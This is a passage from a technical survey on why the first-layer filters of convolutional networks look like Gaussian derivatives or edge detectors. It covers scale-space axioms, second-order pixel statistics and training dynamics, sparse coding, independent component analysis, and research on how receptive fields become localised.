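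The example uses an extreme contrast, but a ratio of about the square of the distance between the peaks, measured in peak widths, is enough. For peaks 10 widths apart, that is about 100. Every kernel with α below 2 has heavy tails, so non-enhancement excludes them all. In *The circular SiZer, inferred persistence of shape parameters*, Huckemann, Kim and colleagues (2016) credit Lindeberg with emphasising this distinction. They also note that, for one-dimensional statistical data, kernels that create false peaks usually do so only at fairly small scales, so a kernel may break such a rule and still be useful.

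Non-enhancement is not the only way back to the Gaussian. Starting from the non-negative kernels in the family, any one of these conditions is enough:

| Added requirement | Why only α = 2 satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Non-enhancement of local extrema | Heavy tails let distant light raise a maximum |
| Finite variance | The variance is infinite for every α below 2 |
| A rate of change that depends only on derivatives at the point | α must be an even whole number |
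| Separability into a horizontal and a vertical blur | (ω_x² + ω_y²)^(α/2) splits into separate terms only for α = 2 |
| Covariance under tilting, with the semi-group property holding between differently stretched kernels | Only for Gaussians is the combined blur another stretched copy of the same kernel |

Separability reduces computation, but it refers to the axes of a pixel grid, which have no special meaning for an eye. The condition on tilting is better motivated because real surfaces tilt. Blurring with one stretched Gaussian and then another adds their covariance matrices, so the result is also a stretched Gaussian. Blurring with two stretched Poisson kernels adds the exponents of their Fourier transforms, which are square roots of quadratic expressions, and the sum of two such roots is generally not another one. If we accept the argument from tilted surfaces, we can therefore derive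 the Gaussian without assuming non-enhancement, but we need a stronger semi-group property.

Any 7×7 filter has finite variance because it has no weights outside its 49 pixels, so the Cauchy kernel is not a serious alternative model of filters in a network like ConvNeXt. However, a family of 7×7 filters cannot satisfy the semi-group property exactly, since applying two in succession generally combines pixels from a 13×13 area.

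### Dropping the semi-group property

In *A Multiple Parameter Linear Scale-Space for one dimensional Signal Classification*, Luxemburg and Damelin (2023) dropped the semi-group property and positivity. They kept linearity, translation covariance and scale covariance, and added a strong version of non-enhancement. Under this condition, further blurring must lower brightness wherever the signal curves downwards and raise it wherever the signal curves upwards, at every point and not only at peaks and troughs.

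Their proof starts from an arbitrary shape h, stretched to every scale. The condition on curvature has to hold for every possible signal, which forces the rate of change of the kernel to be proportional to its second derivative. This gives a differential equation for h, and its solutions have Fourier transforms of the form

|ω|^p · exp(−sω²/2), with p ≥ 0

along with antisymmetric versions for p > 0 and mixtures of the two. The case p = 0 is the Gaussian. The antisymmetric solution with p = 1 is its first derivative, and the symmetric one with p = 2 is its second derivative. Values such as p = 1.5 give fractional derivatives, which lie between the ordinary ones.

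In this derivation the derivatives follow from the requirements, whereas Lindeberg adds them after deriving the blur. But the requirements do not favour whole-number orders, so a bank of filters with p = 1.5 satisfies them just as well as one with p = 1 and p = 2. The result also applies only to one-dimensional signals.

The semi-group property excludes every order except p = 0, because applying a filter of order p twice multiplies the Fourier transforms and gives a filter of order 2p. Gaussian derivatives therefore do not have the property, since two first derivatives in succession make a second derivative. The property applies to the blur inside an edge filter but not to the whole filter. Most of the filters that people compare with the theory are edge or bar filters, so testing the property on them requires separating the blur from the differentiation.

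### Cameras and pixel grids

In October 2026, Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, relaxed the axioms in another direction. Shocher asked which blur turns a photograph into the one that the same camera would have taken from S times as far away. If Ĥ(ω) is the fraction of contrast that the camera preserves at frequency ω, the required blur multiplies each frequency that the camera can record by

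Ĥ(Sω) / Ĥ(ω)

Two such reductions in succession equal one larger reduction, because the intermediate factors cancel. This property replaces the semi-group property. The theory keeps linearity and, after allowing for the change in pixel size, translation covariance. It requires neither non-enhancement nor that the kernels for different scales be stretched copies of one shape. Every camera therefore has its own consistent family of kernels.

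If a camera's blur were an ideal Gaussian, the kernels would be Gaussian too. With a blur variance of 1, halving the image requires an extra blur with variance 3, and reducing it to a quarter requires 15. Halving twice gives the same total, 3 + 4 · 3 = 15, because the second blur works on pixels twice as wide. The common practice of stretching one anti-aliasing kernel would use variances of 4 and 16 for the same reductions, but halving twice would then give 4 + 4 · 4 = 20 instead of 16.

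No real camera has an exactly Gaussian kernel, because a finite aperture removes all detail above some frequency, whereas a Gaussian only weakens it. But the error can be small. For σ = 1 pixel, a Gaussian preserves just 0.7 per cent of the contrast at the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent, so cutting it off there changes little. The method of resizing can also make little difference. In Shocher's tests with two cameras, which used kernels fitted to a twofold reduction to predict threefold and fourfold reductions, the camera-based rule was only 0.2 to 0.6 decibels more accurate than stretching. The work weakens the claim that consistency across scales requires a Gaussian, but the Gaussian remains a good approximation for blurring photographs.

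Pixel grids cause a different problem. Lindeberg (2001), in *Linear Spatio-Temporal Scale-Space*, points out that scale covariance makes sense only for continuous images. Enlarging a grid by a factor of 1.3, for instance, moves most of its points off the grid. Non-enhancement still makes sense, because a pixel can be brighter than its neighbours. Combined with symmetry and the semi-group property, it again leaves one family in one dimension, the discrete analogue of the Gaussian kernel:

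T(n; s) = e⁻ˢ Iₙ(s)

where n counts pixels from the centre and Iₙ is a modified Bessel function. The corresponding diffusion equation replaces the second derivative by a difference between neighbours:

∂L/∂s = ½ (L(n + 1) − 2L(n) + L(n − 1))

At a local maximum neither neighbour is brighter, so the right-hand side cannot be positive and the maximum cannot rise.

Sampling the continuous Gaussian at each pixel does not preserve these properties. At σ = 0.3, the sampled Gaussian has a central weight of 1.33 and weights of only about 0.005 on either side, so it mostly brightens the image and hardly blurs it. The weights of the discrete analogue, however, always sum to 1, and their variance is exactly s. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, finds that sampling works well when σ is above about 1 pixel but becomes inaccurate for derivatives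 when σ is below about 0.75. Neural networks that learn the scales of Gaussian derivative filters often learn fine ones, so a poor match between a small learned filter and a sampled Gaussian derivative may come from the sampling.

Live vision can use only past images, so it cannot use a Gaussian to smooth over time. Lindeberg (2015), in *Time-causal and time-recursive spatio-temporal receptive fields*, instead uses a chain of filters that each give exponentially decreasing weight to older inputs, and keeps the Gaussian for smoothing over space.

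### What the axioms leave free

Together, the axioms determine only the blur. They allow derivatives of any order. They also leave open how a filter combines colours, for example whether an edge filter compares light with dark or red with green.

Covariance requires a continuous range of sizes, orientations and elongations, but a network has a limited number of filters. The axioms do not determine which values the filters should take, how finely those values should be spaced, or how often each kind of filter should occur. A layer with 90 first derivatives and 6 second derivatives fits the axioms as well as one with 6 first derivatives and 90 second derivatives. Predicting these frequencies requires further assumptions, for example about how often surfaces face in each direction.

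The axioms also leave open how later steps combine the responses. A network can add them with any weights, and enough derivatives can add up to almost any filter, even a Gabor function with many stripes. The theory therefore makes a testable claim about shapes only if researchers limit the number and order of the derivatives before looking at the learned filters.

### Whether training favours the axioms

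The training loss contains no term for any of the axioms, so they can influence a single layer only if satisfying them helps reduce the network's classification errors.

It is hard to see how training for accuracy would favor the semi-group property. A trained layer has a fixed set of filters, and the network never compares two successive blurs with one larger blur. Most architectures also apply a nonlinear step before the next spatial filter. Non-enhancement is also hard to connect with accuracy, because a filter that sharpens faint texture raises local maxima and may help to distinguish fur from cloth.

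Scale covariance is the axiom that training most plausibly favours. Photographs show dogs at many sizes, all with the label "dog", so a network makes fewer errors if it recognises them at every size. But this favours invariance in the final answer, which the network could achieve with filters of any shape at several sizes, or by learning separate features for near and distant dogs. Even if training did produce scale covariance, that axiom would not determine the shape of the filters.

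An experiment in time-series forecasting gives a little evidence on whether training finds the Gaussian unaided. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Multi-Scale Time-Series Modeling with a Single Operator*, smooth the input with weights from the discrete analogue of the Gaussian kernel and let training set the scales. They cite its uniqueness under the discrete axioms as a reason for this choice. On one dataset and forecasting horizon, they compared several versions:

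| Smoothing of the input | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Discrete Gaussian formula, separate scale for each distance | 0.480 |
| Discrete Gaussian, one scale | 0.489 |
| None | 0.492 |
| Moving average | 0.493 |
| Freely learned kernel | 0.524 |

The free kernel did worst, so training alone did not produce the benefits of Gaussian smoothing. The Gaussian shape itself helped little, because only the single-scale version uses a true discrete Gaussian, and it barely improved on no smoothing. The best version takes each weight from a Gaussian of a different width. The resulting kernel generally lacks the semi-group property, so its advantage is not evidence for the axioms. This is also a single comparison in forecasting rather than vision, which makes it weak evidence about image filters.

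The best defence of the theory is that the axioms describe what a general-purpose first stage needs, whatever learning process produces it. Lindeberg argues that a system that does not know in advance which structures matter has to measure the image at a wide range of sizes. A network that must distinguish 1,000 classes at varying distances and angles is in a similar position. Its later layers share the first layer's outputs, so they would have less to learn if those outputs changed in an orderly way with the view. Training could also favour some blurring because it reduces noise. On this account, the loss need not contain the axioms, because filters that roughly satisfy them would make the whole task easier.

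This is a reasonable empirical hypothesis about training, but the proof shows only which blur satisfies the axioms exactly. It does not show that filters which satisfy them approximately must be nearly Gaussian, or that gradient descent will find such filters. If variation in viewing distance and angle causes the resemblance, networks should learn less Gaussian-like filters when every training image shows its object at the same size and from the same angle.

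## The case for training dynamics: second-order image statistics

If training favours the axioms, it should do so because the resulting filters help the network. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022, presented at ICML 2023), Chowers and Weiss argue instead that first-layer filters look alike because the photographs used for training have similar correlations between neighbouring pixels. Given these correlations, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the error, produces similar first layers whether or not they are the best ones for recognising objects. Their explanation uses only second-order statistics, which are the variances of pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels.

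### The energy profile

Two networks can do the same job with different individual filters, so Chowers and Weiss compare whole first layers. In a layer with 3×3 filters and three colour channels, each filter covers a patch of 27 numbers. Principal component analysis expresses any such patch as a weighted sum of 27 fixed patterns, called components, whose coefficients are uncorrelated across patches. Patches vary most along the first component and least along the last. Because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, the components run roughly from smooth patterns with low spatial frequency to finely alternating ones with high spatial frequency.

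Let u_i be the i-th component and w_k the k-th of K filters. The energy profile consists of the numbers e_i, where

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_kᵀ u_i)²

The term w_kᵀ u_i is the response of filter k to the pattern u_i, so e_i measures how strongly the whole bank responds to that pattern. With random starting weights, the profile of e_i is nearly flat. After training, it peaks at intermediate frequencies.

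Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by correlation. They used two common architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, and three image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and CelebA contains faces. The table gives the average correlation between profiles. All comparisons except the one with ResNet are between VGG networks.

| Images | Different random starts | Different numbers of filters | VGG and ResNet | True and random labels |
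|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The correlation between trained and untrained profiles was close to zero. This means little on its own, because a nearly flat profile has only chance variations to correlate with. The high correlations between trained networks are more informative, although two hump-shaped profiles can correlate strongly and still differ in detail.

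### Random first layers and random labels

The hump might exist because it helps recognition. Fine detail is often noisy, and very low frequencies depend heavily on lighting, so a network could benefit from concentrating on the frequencies in between. Chowers and Weiss tested this idea in two ways.

First, they froze the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. In deep networks, this made almost no difference to loss or accuracy on training or validation images. The gap was larger in shallower networks, which have fewer later layers to compensate. (Freezing random spatial filters throughout a network can reduce accuracy more. In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), the drop was less than 2 per cent for some architectures and at least 16 per cent for others.) A deep network can therefore reach nearly the same loss without the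 hump, so the need for a low loss does not explain why the hump appears.

The experiment tests the outcome of training, but the first layer may still affect its speed. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a network designed for very fast training. Its first layer is initialised to remove the correlations within 2×2 patches, and the layer's filter weights then stay frozen. The paper calls this initialisation the network's most impactful feature.

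In the second test, Chowers and Weiss gave every image a random label, so the network could only memorise the training set. The resulting profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from training on true labels, even though no filter should be especially good for recognising arbitrary classes.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) had already used a symmetry argument to prove part of this result for inputs with a Gaussian distribution. If the labels are random and the starting weights favour no direction, reversing the sign of one principal component in every input leaves the training problem statistically the same. The distribution of trained weights must therefore also stay the same under the reversal. But the reversal would change the sign of any correlation between the weights along that component and those along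 another, so these correlations must be zero. The filters therefore have the same principal components as the data.

The proof does not determine how much weight each component gets. In experiments, Maennel and colleagues found that the weight first rose and then fell as the component's variance increased, with both random and real labels. They also sampled new random filters with the same covariance as filters trained on random labels. Initializing a small network with these sampled filters sped up training almost as much as initializing it with the trained ones.

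Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, extended the comparison to deeper layers. They trained a VGG network with 7×7 filters on ImageNet and computed the principal components of the filters in each layer. The same patterns appeared in every layer from the second onwards, and they also appeared, slightly distorted, when the network was trained on random labels. The weights that mix channels, however, had a similarity of only about 0.2 between true and random labels, on a scale where 1 means agreement up to sampling noise. The labels therefore seem to influence mostly how the network combines channels.

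### Why a linear network learns low frequencies first

To explain the hump, Chowers and Weiss analysed a network simple enough to solve exactly. It applies K filters to an image, averages each filter's responses over all positions and adds up the averages to predict a numerical label. The network is linear, and training reduces the squared error. Their theorem assumes that the filters start close to zero, that different patches of an image are uncorrelated, and that the label is uncorrelated with each principal component of the patches.

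The prediction depends only on the average filter, w̄. One step of gradient descent changes it to

w̄(t + 1) = w̄(t) − η(A w̄(t) − b)

where η is the step size, A describes how the averaged patches vary and b is the average product of patch and label. If patches are uncorrelated, A has the same principal components as the patches, so each component of the filter develops independently of the others. Let a_i be the amount of component i in the average filter and λ_i² the variance of patches along that component. Absorbing constant factors into η and b gives

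a_i(t + 1) = (1 − ηλ_i²) a_i(t) + η b_i

Starting from zero, this adds up to a geometric series:

a_i(t) = b_i · [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i²

With unlimited data, b_i would be zero, because the label is uncorrelated with the component. A finite dataset always contains small chance correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λ_i. The energy profile is therefore

e_i ∝ [1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t] / λ_i

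The labels have dropped out of the formula, which is why it applies equally to true and random ones.

This step of the proof in the 2022 version assumes slightly too much, namely that the size of each b_i is practically certain once the dataset is large. As the dataset grows, the typical size of a chance correlation and its spread shrink at the same rate, so the ratio between two components stays random. The formula holds for the typical profile over many random labellings, but a single run of this one-output network could depart from it considerably.

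To see how the profile develops, suppose a smooth component has λ = 10 and a fine one has λ = 1, so their variances are 100 and 1, and let η = 0.001. After 10 iterations, the smooth component has (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/10 = 0.065 and the fine one has (1 − 0.999¹⁰)/1 = 0.010.

| Iteration | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the smooth component | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Energy of the fine component | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

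The smooth component develops first because a weight's gradient grows with the variance of its input. This component is almost fully developed after 100 iterations, while the fine component takes thousands. The filters are more sensitive to the smooth component at first, but once the fine component has developed, they are ten times as sensitive to it as to the smooth one.

This limit is a whitening transformation, which removes correlations and equalises variance across components. The response to component i of real patches has strength e_i λ_i. After 10 iterations, this strength is 0.65 for the smooth component and 0.01 for the fine one. After 10,000, it is 1.0 for both. When all frequencies are equally strong, as in white noise, responses at different positions are uncorrelated.

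Training normally stops well before this limit. At any iteration, the formula peaks where λ is about 1.12/√(ηt). Training has already whitened the components with larger variance and has barely begun on those with smaller variance, which produces the hump. In the linear network, this partial whitening is a by-product of limited training time, whereas Joseph Atick and Norman Redlich derived a similar one in 1990 as a goal for early vision, arguing that whitening should cover only the components much stronger than the noise.

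### Tests on real networks

The formula fits networks far more complicated than the one in the theorem. For each network, Chowers and Weiss chose the iteration number t that best matched its profile. The average correlations were 0.90 for ImageNet, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with 0.1 for random starting weights. Because t was fitted, these correlations test the shape of the curve but not its timing.

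They also tested for whitening directly by measuring the correlation between colour values 10 pixels apart, which perfect whitening would reduce to zero. The correlation was above 0.5 in the original images. Random filters left it almost unchanged, and learned filters reduced it to about 0.2.

The most convincing tests changed one possible cause at a time. The first strengthened a single principal component in every patch without changing the labels. The formula still matched the learned profile when its variances were changed in the same way. The second kept the images but sorted them into ten new classes by how much energy they had along a chosen component. With the 15th component, the correlation between the profile learned from these labels and the one learned from random labels fell to about zero. Labels can therefore shape the first layer, but ordinary class labels have little effect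 on the profile because they are almost unrelated to individual patch components.

The sorting experiment also goes beyond the theorem, which requires the label to be uncorrelated with the signed amount of a component. The new labels are based on energy, which ignores the sign, so they still meet this condition if positive and negative amounts are equally common. A linear network would then hardly respond to the labels, but the nonlinear networks did.

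The assumption that patches are uncorrelated is a more serious problem, because the measured correlation is 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels. In a real photograph, the responses of a linear edge filter largely cancel when the network averages them over the whole image, because almost every pixel counts once with a positive weight and once with a negative one. A linear network of this kind would therefore learn mainly about average colour. Real networks avoid the cancellation by applying a nonlinearity before they average, so the theorem does not fully explain why the formula describes their profiles well.

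Related theories support the idea that variance sets the order of learning, although architecture matters too. According to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), small linear filters that learn to remove noise from images also converge first along the patch components with the largest variance. In images generated with these filters, however, reducing the filter size weakened this ordering and sometimes reversed it. In *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) likewise conclude that the structures of the data and the network together determine how a linear network learns.

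*Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different second-order rule, which covers every layer. It relates the covariance of a layer's filters to the changes in an input patch that most affect the network's output. The paper reports high correlations between the two in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Under this rule, labels can influence the filters at any depth, because they help determine which changes affect the output.

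### A challenge from long training

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, dispute that trained first layers always end up far from random ones. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Once the network fitted its training images perfectly, its first layer became more like a random layer again. This did not happen with ordinary gradient descent, in narrower networks, or when they effectively switched off Adam's adjustment. Sharon and Dar suggest that Chowers and Weiss missed the effect because they trained for far fewer passes, in one case 200.

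The two groups measured different things. Sharon and Dar used centred kernel alignment, which compares two layers by how similar each pair of images is in their outputs and gives 1 for complete agreement. High-variance components dominate this measure. In the two-component example, a layer equally sensitive to both components and a layer three times as sensitive to the fine one as to the other still have an alignment of 0.997. A score close to 1 is therefore compatible with a large change in the energy profile. A second measure, based on classifiers trained on the layer's output, also showed a return towards random layers, but only a temporary one.

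The result still fits poorly with the linear theory, which predicts that whitening increases with training time. Measuring the energy profiles of these networks would show whether Adam undoes this whitening.

### Different filters with the same profile

Even a perfect match to the energy profile would not tell us what the filters look like. Suppose filter a has an edge in the left half of the patch and filter b has the same edge in the right half. We can replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which each cover both halves. For any component u, the total energy stays the same:

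((a + b)ᵀu)²/2 + ((a − b)ᵀu)²/2 = (aᵀu)² + (bᵀu)²

The same holds for any rotation of the filter bank, meaning any mixing of its filters by an orthogonal matrix. The profile determines how strongly the bank covers each frequency, but not whether its filters are localised edges, stripes across the whole patch or patterns that look like noise.

The linear network's filter bank can have the right profile without resembling AlexNet's collection of edges and blobs. Every filter receives the same update, so training adds the same pattern to all K filters, and chance correlations determine the signs of that pattern's components.

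Gaussian derivatives can produce a similar hump in sensitivity across frequencies. The strength of a frequency ω in photographs falls roughly as 1/|ω|, so whitening requires a sensitivity that rises in proportion to |ω|. Together, the first derivatives g_x and g_y have a sensitivity of |ω| · exp(−σ²|ω|²/2), which rises in the same way at low frequencies and falls at high ones. But a set of Gabor functions with suitable frequencies could also produce a hump, so the hump is not evidence for either family.

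An extension of the theory shows this ambiguity. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied networks that learn without labels, by giving similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. Their network has a nonlinearity before the averaging step, which avoids the cancellation problem. They proved that, for simple alterations and images whose statistics are the same at every position, the best solution includes partial whitening. The training objective rewards this whitening, whereas in the 2022 theory whitening is a by-product of gradient descent. The best solution is again not unique, because multiplying the outputs by an orthogonal matrix gives an equally good one.

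In Torralba and Weiss's experiments with 11×11 filters, simple alterations such as shifted crops produced sinusoidal stripes across the whole filter, on both photographs and artificial noise. The stronger alterations now in use, which also vary the crop's size and proportions and distort colours, produced much more localised filters. They suggest that localised filters respond more consistently to the two altered copies. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the training task can determine whether the filters become striped or localised.

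Second-order statistics cannot explain localised edge filters, because they don't capture what makes an edge. If an image's statistics are the same at every position, the correlations between pixels depend only on the strengths of its frequencies. An edge also requires the frequencies to line up at one place, which depends on their phases. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from photographs of lace. They tested it on the original images and on versions with the phases swapped between the two classes. Early in training, the network did equally well on both, so it was using only the strengths of the frequencies. Later it did worse on the swapped images, which shows that it had begun to use phase. A theory of localised edge filters therefore has to include higher-order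 statistics, as independent component analysis does. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) compares AlexNet's filters with the results of both independent and principal component analysis.

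## The case for natural image structure: sparse and higher-order statistics

A learning rule that uses only the correlations between pixels tends to produce stripes across the whole filter. In a large collection of photographs, the correlation between two pixels depends on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on their position in the image. Because of this translation invariance, multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix amounts to convolving it with a fixed blur. Convolving a sine wave with the blur changes only the wave's strength, so sine waves are the principal components. A localised filter is a sum of many sine waves, and the covariance matrix rescales each by a different factor, which changes the filter's shape.

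In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field computed the principal components of 8×8 patches from natural scenes. These components looked identical to those of images with the same frequency amplitudes but random phases, which contain no edges.

Correlations also fail to capture lines. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) started with an image of tangled, squiggly lines. They recorded how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then synthesised a new image with the same pair statistics, but the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the statistics of whole 3×3 blocks, short oriented strokes reappeared, even though each block extends only one pixel from its centre. In a line, three or more pixels in a row have matching values, and pair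 statistics do not record this.

### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field proposed that any one photograph contains only a few of the many structures that photographs can contain. They described a patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φ_i, called basis functions, with coefficients a_i, and minimised

E = Σ_{x,y} [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, and λ sets the balance between the two. Here σ is a constant that scales the coefficients, not a blur width. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results.

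All three functions penalize activity less when it is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. With S(x) = |x| and σ = 1, a single coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 1. Two coefficients of 0.71 have the same total energy, since 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1, but their total penalty is 1.42. If edges are common, an edge-shaped basis function greatly reduces the penalty, because one coefficient can represent an edge that would otherwise require many sine waves.

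Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on about 400,000 patches of 16×16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. They whitened the photographs first, because squared error would otherwise give most of the weight to low frequencies. Training alternated between finding the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the basis functions to lower the average loss.

Almost all the resulting basis functions were localised, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies. On average they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex. The model sums basis functions to build an image, whereas a filter measures an image, so Olshausen and Field also mapped how each coefficient responded to single spots of light. These maps were very similar in shape to the basis functions.

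### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent. Whitening makes the outputs uncorrelated, but they stay uncorrelated under any rotation of the filter bank. Independence can single out one rotation only if the data are non-Gaussian, because uncorrelated Gaussian outputs are already independent.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997) applied a method of this kind to photographs in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. In the conference version, Bell and Sejnowski (1996) reported that some of the filters were Gabor-like and resembled those from sparse coding. The outputs were also sparser than those of principal components or zero-phase whitening filters, which equalise power across frequencies without shifting their phase.

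Zero-phase whitening is a partial exception to the argument about stripes. It uses only correlations, but its filters are small and localised because it is the whitening transformation that changes the image least. These filters are round if the correlations are the same in every direction. Correlations can therefore produce localised filters when a method adds a suitable constraint, but the filters' orientation must still have another source.

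It is less clear how much a visual system gains from oriented filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that some studies found insignificant higher-order correlation in natural images, while others reported an extra gain of more than 100 per cent for independent component analysis. The independence assumption is also false for photographs, because edge filters along the same contour tend to respond together. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, replaced this assumption in sparse coding with learned interactions between coefficients. The basis functions were still localised, oriented and Gabor-like, so their shapes do not depend on the assumption.

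### Localisation without a sparsity objective

Sparse coding and independent component analysis reward sparse or independent outputs directly. A classifier's loss contains no such term, so a theory of learned filters has to show that gradient descent picks up higher-order structure anyway. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested this with artificial images. They drew Gaussian noise z whose correlations depended only on distance, then passed each pixel through a saturating function:

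x = erf(gz/√2) / Z(g)

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. When the gain g is small, the curve is nearly straight over the relevant range and the image stays almost Gaussian. When g is large, most pixels end up near one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark regions with sharp edges. The network had to distinguish images whose correlation length was 10 per cent of the image's width from images where it was 20 per cent.

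The network was fully connected. Each of its 100 hidden units had a separate weight for each of the 28×28 pixels, so the architecture did not confine units to small areas of the image. The network classified more than 98 per cent of the images correctly. About half the units developed localised receptive fields, and the others learned combinations of a few high-frequency waves.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance in each class as the original images. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but none of the units became localised, and all of them learned combinations of waves instead. This is the cleanest evidence that higher-order structure causes localisation, because the architecture, the task and the correlations stayed the same.

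To find the mechanism, they reduced the network to one neuron and kept only the lowest-order terms in its weights w. Averaged over the two classes, the weights then change at the rate

dw/dt = (c₂ + c₄q) C w + c₄ ΔT w³

C is the covariance of the pixels, q = wᵀCw is the variance of the neuron's summed input, and c₂ and c₄ are coefficients. The fourth-order cumulant ΔT is the part of the four-pixel statistics that covariances cannot account for, and w³ means that ΔT is multiplied by w three times. For Gaussian images, ΔT is zero and the equation acts on each wave separately. A wave then stops changing only if its strength is zero or the terms from the two classes cancel at its frequency. All frequencies share the same few coefficients, so the terms can cancel at only a few frequencies, and the other waves must vanish.

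When Ingrosso and Goldt included ΔT, the weights became more localised as the gain increased, but without it the weights did not localise at any gain.

### Which higher-order statistics matter

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out which kinds of non-Gaussian data have this effect. They analysed one neuron that replaces negative sums with zero and learns to output 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for the others. Early in training, and up to a constant factor, the weight at pixel i changes at the rate

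φ(a_i) − [(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w]_i

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the two classes. The second term depends only on covariances and limits the size of the weights. In the first term, a_i is the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's summed input over the images with long-range correlations. For pixels with a variance of 1, the function φ is approximately

φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) · (a + (3 − κ)a³/6)

The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of the pixel values. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and 1 for pixels that take only the values +1 and −1.

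If κ is below 3, the cubic term is positive and amplifies strong correlations disproportionately. For two-valued pixels, the exact φ exceeds its linear part by 1 per cent at a = 0.2 and by 14 per cent at a = 0.6. If the weights in one patch start slightly larger than the rest, they therefore grow faster and come to dominate the filter. If κ is well above 3, the effect reverses and the weights spread out into waves.

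Simulations matched this analysis. Across 30 random starts, the weights were almost maximally localised when κ was below 3 and hardly localised when it was above 3. For two-valued images, the equation also predicted the exact position of the peak in 26 of 28 runs.

Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough for localisation. Lufkin and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that the neuron learns sine waves from any data with an elliptical distribution, such as Gaussian noise whose overall contrast varies at random from image to image. This noise can be extremely heavy-tailed, but it contains no edges.

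The condition on kurtosis seems to conflict with sparse coding, which relies on outputs with high kurtosis. In one comparison, independent component analysis learned localised filters from data with a pixel kurtosis above 10, where the theory predicts that the neuron learns waves. However, pixel kurtosis and filter output kurtosis can differ greatly for the same image. For example, a row of pixels with values +1 and −1, in which one neighbouring pair in ten differs, has a pixel kurtosis of 1. A filter that subtracts neighbours gives 0 nine times out of ten and ±2 otherwise, so its output has a kurtosis of 10. An image of flat regions with sharp boundaries can satisfy both conditions, but Lufkin and colleagues did not test whether ordinary photographs do.

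The theory also does not account for edge filters. The localised fields it predicts are bumps, closer to a Gaussian than to a Gaussian derivative, and Lufkin and colleagues report no selectivity for orientation. Fields with several lobes appeared in their simulations when the images had already passed through a centre-surround filter, but they found this case difficult to analyse.

### Learning from phases

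The correlations in the data affect how quickly a network can use higher-order structure. Ricci and colleagues, whose cotton and lace experiment showed that networks use frequency strengths before phases, also built artificial data to measure how hard phases are to learn. One class was Gaussian noise with N pixels. For the other, they altered the phase of a single frequency in the same kind of noise without changing the mean or any correlation, so the classes differed only in fourth-order and higher statistics.

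They proved that if all frequencies are equally strong, a single neuron trained on one new example at a time needs on the order of N³ examples. A neuron with random starting weights overlaps the altered wave by only about 1/√N, and the loss depends on the fourth power of that overlap, so the initial signal is of order 1/N². For a 16×16 patch, N³ is about 17 million, although the theorem gives only the growth rate, not the number of examples needed.

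Networks learn from photographs much faster than this, and Ricci and colleagues trace the difference to how frequency strengths fall off in natural images. Learning on the cotton and lace images started much later when they set all strengths to 1. It started sooner when they gave both classes the strengths of one class, even though the strengths then no longer distinguished the classes. A ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs showed the same pattern. Ricci and colleagues also conjecture that the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than N for artificial data with a few dominant frequencies.

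The correlations from the second-order theory therefore help networks learn phases. But the altered pattern in this model is a sine wave, so the model explains the speed of learning but not the shape of localised filters.

### Edge-like filters from second moments

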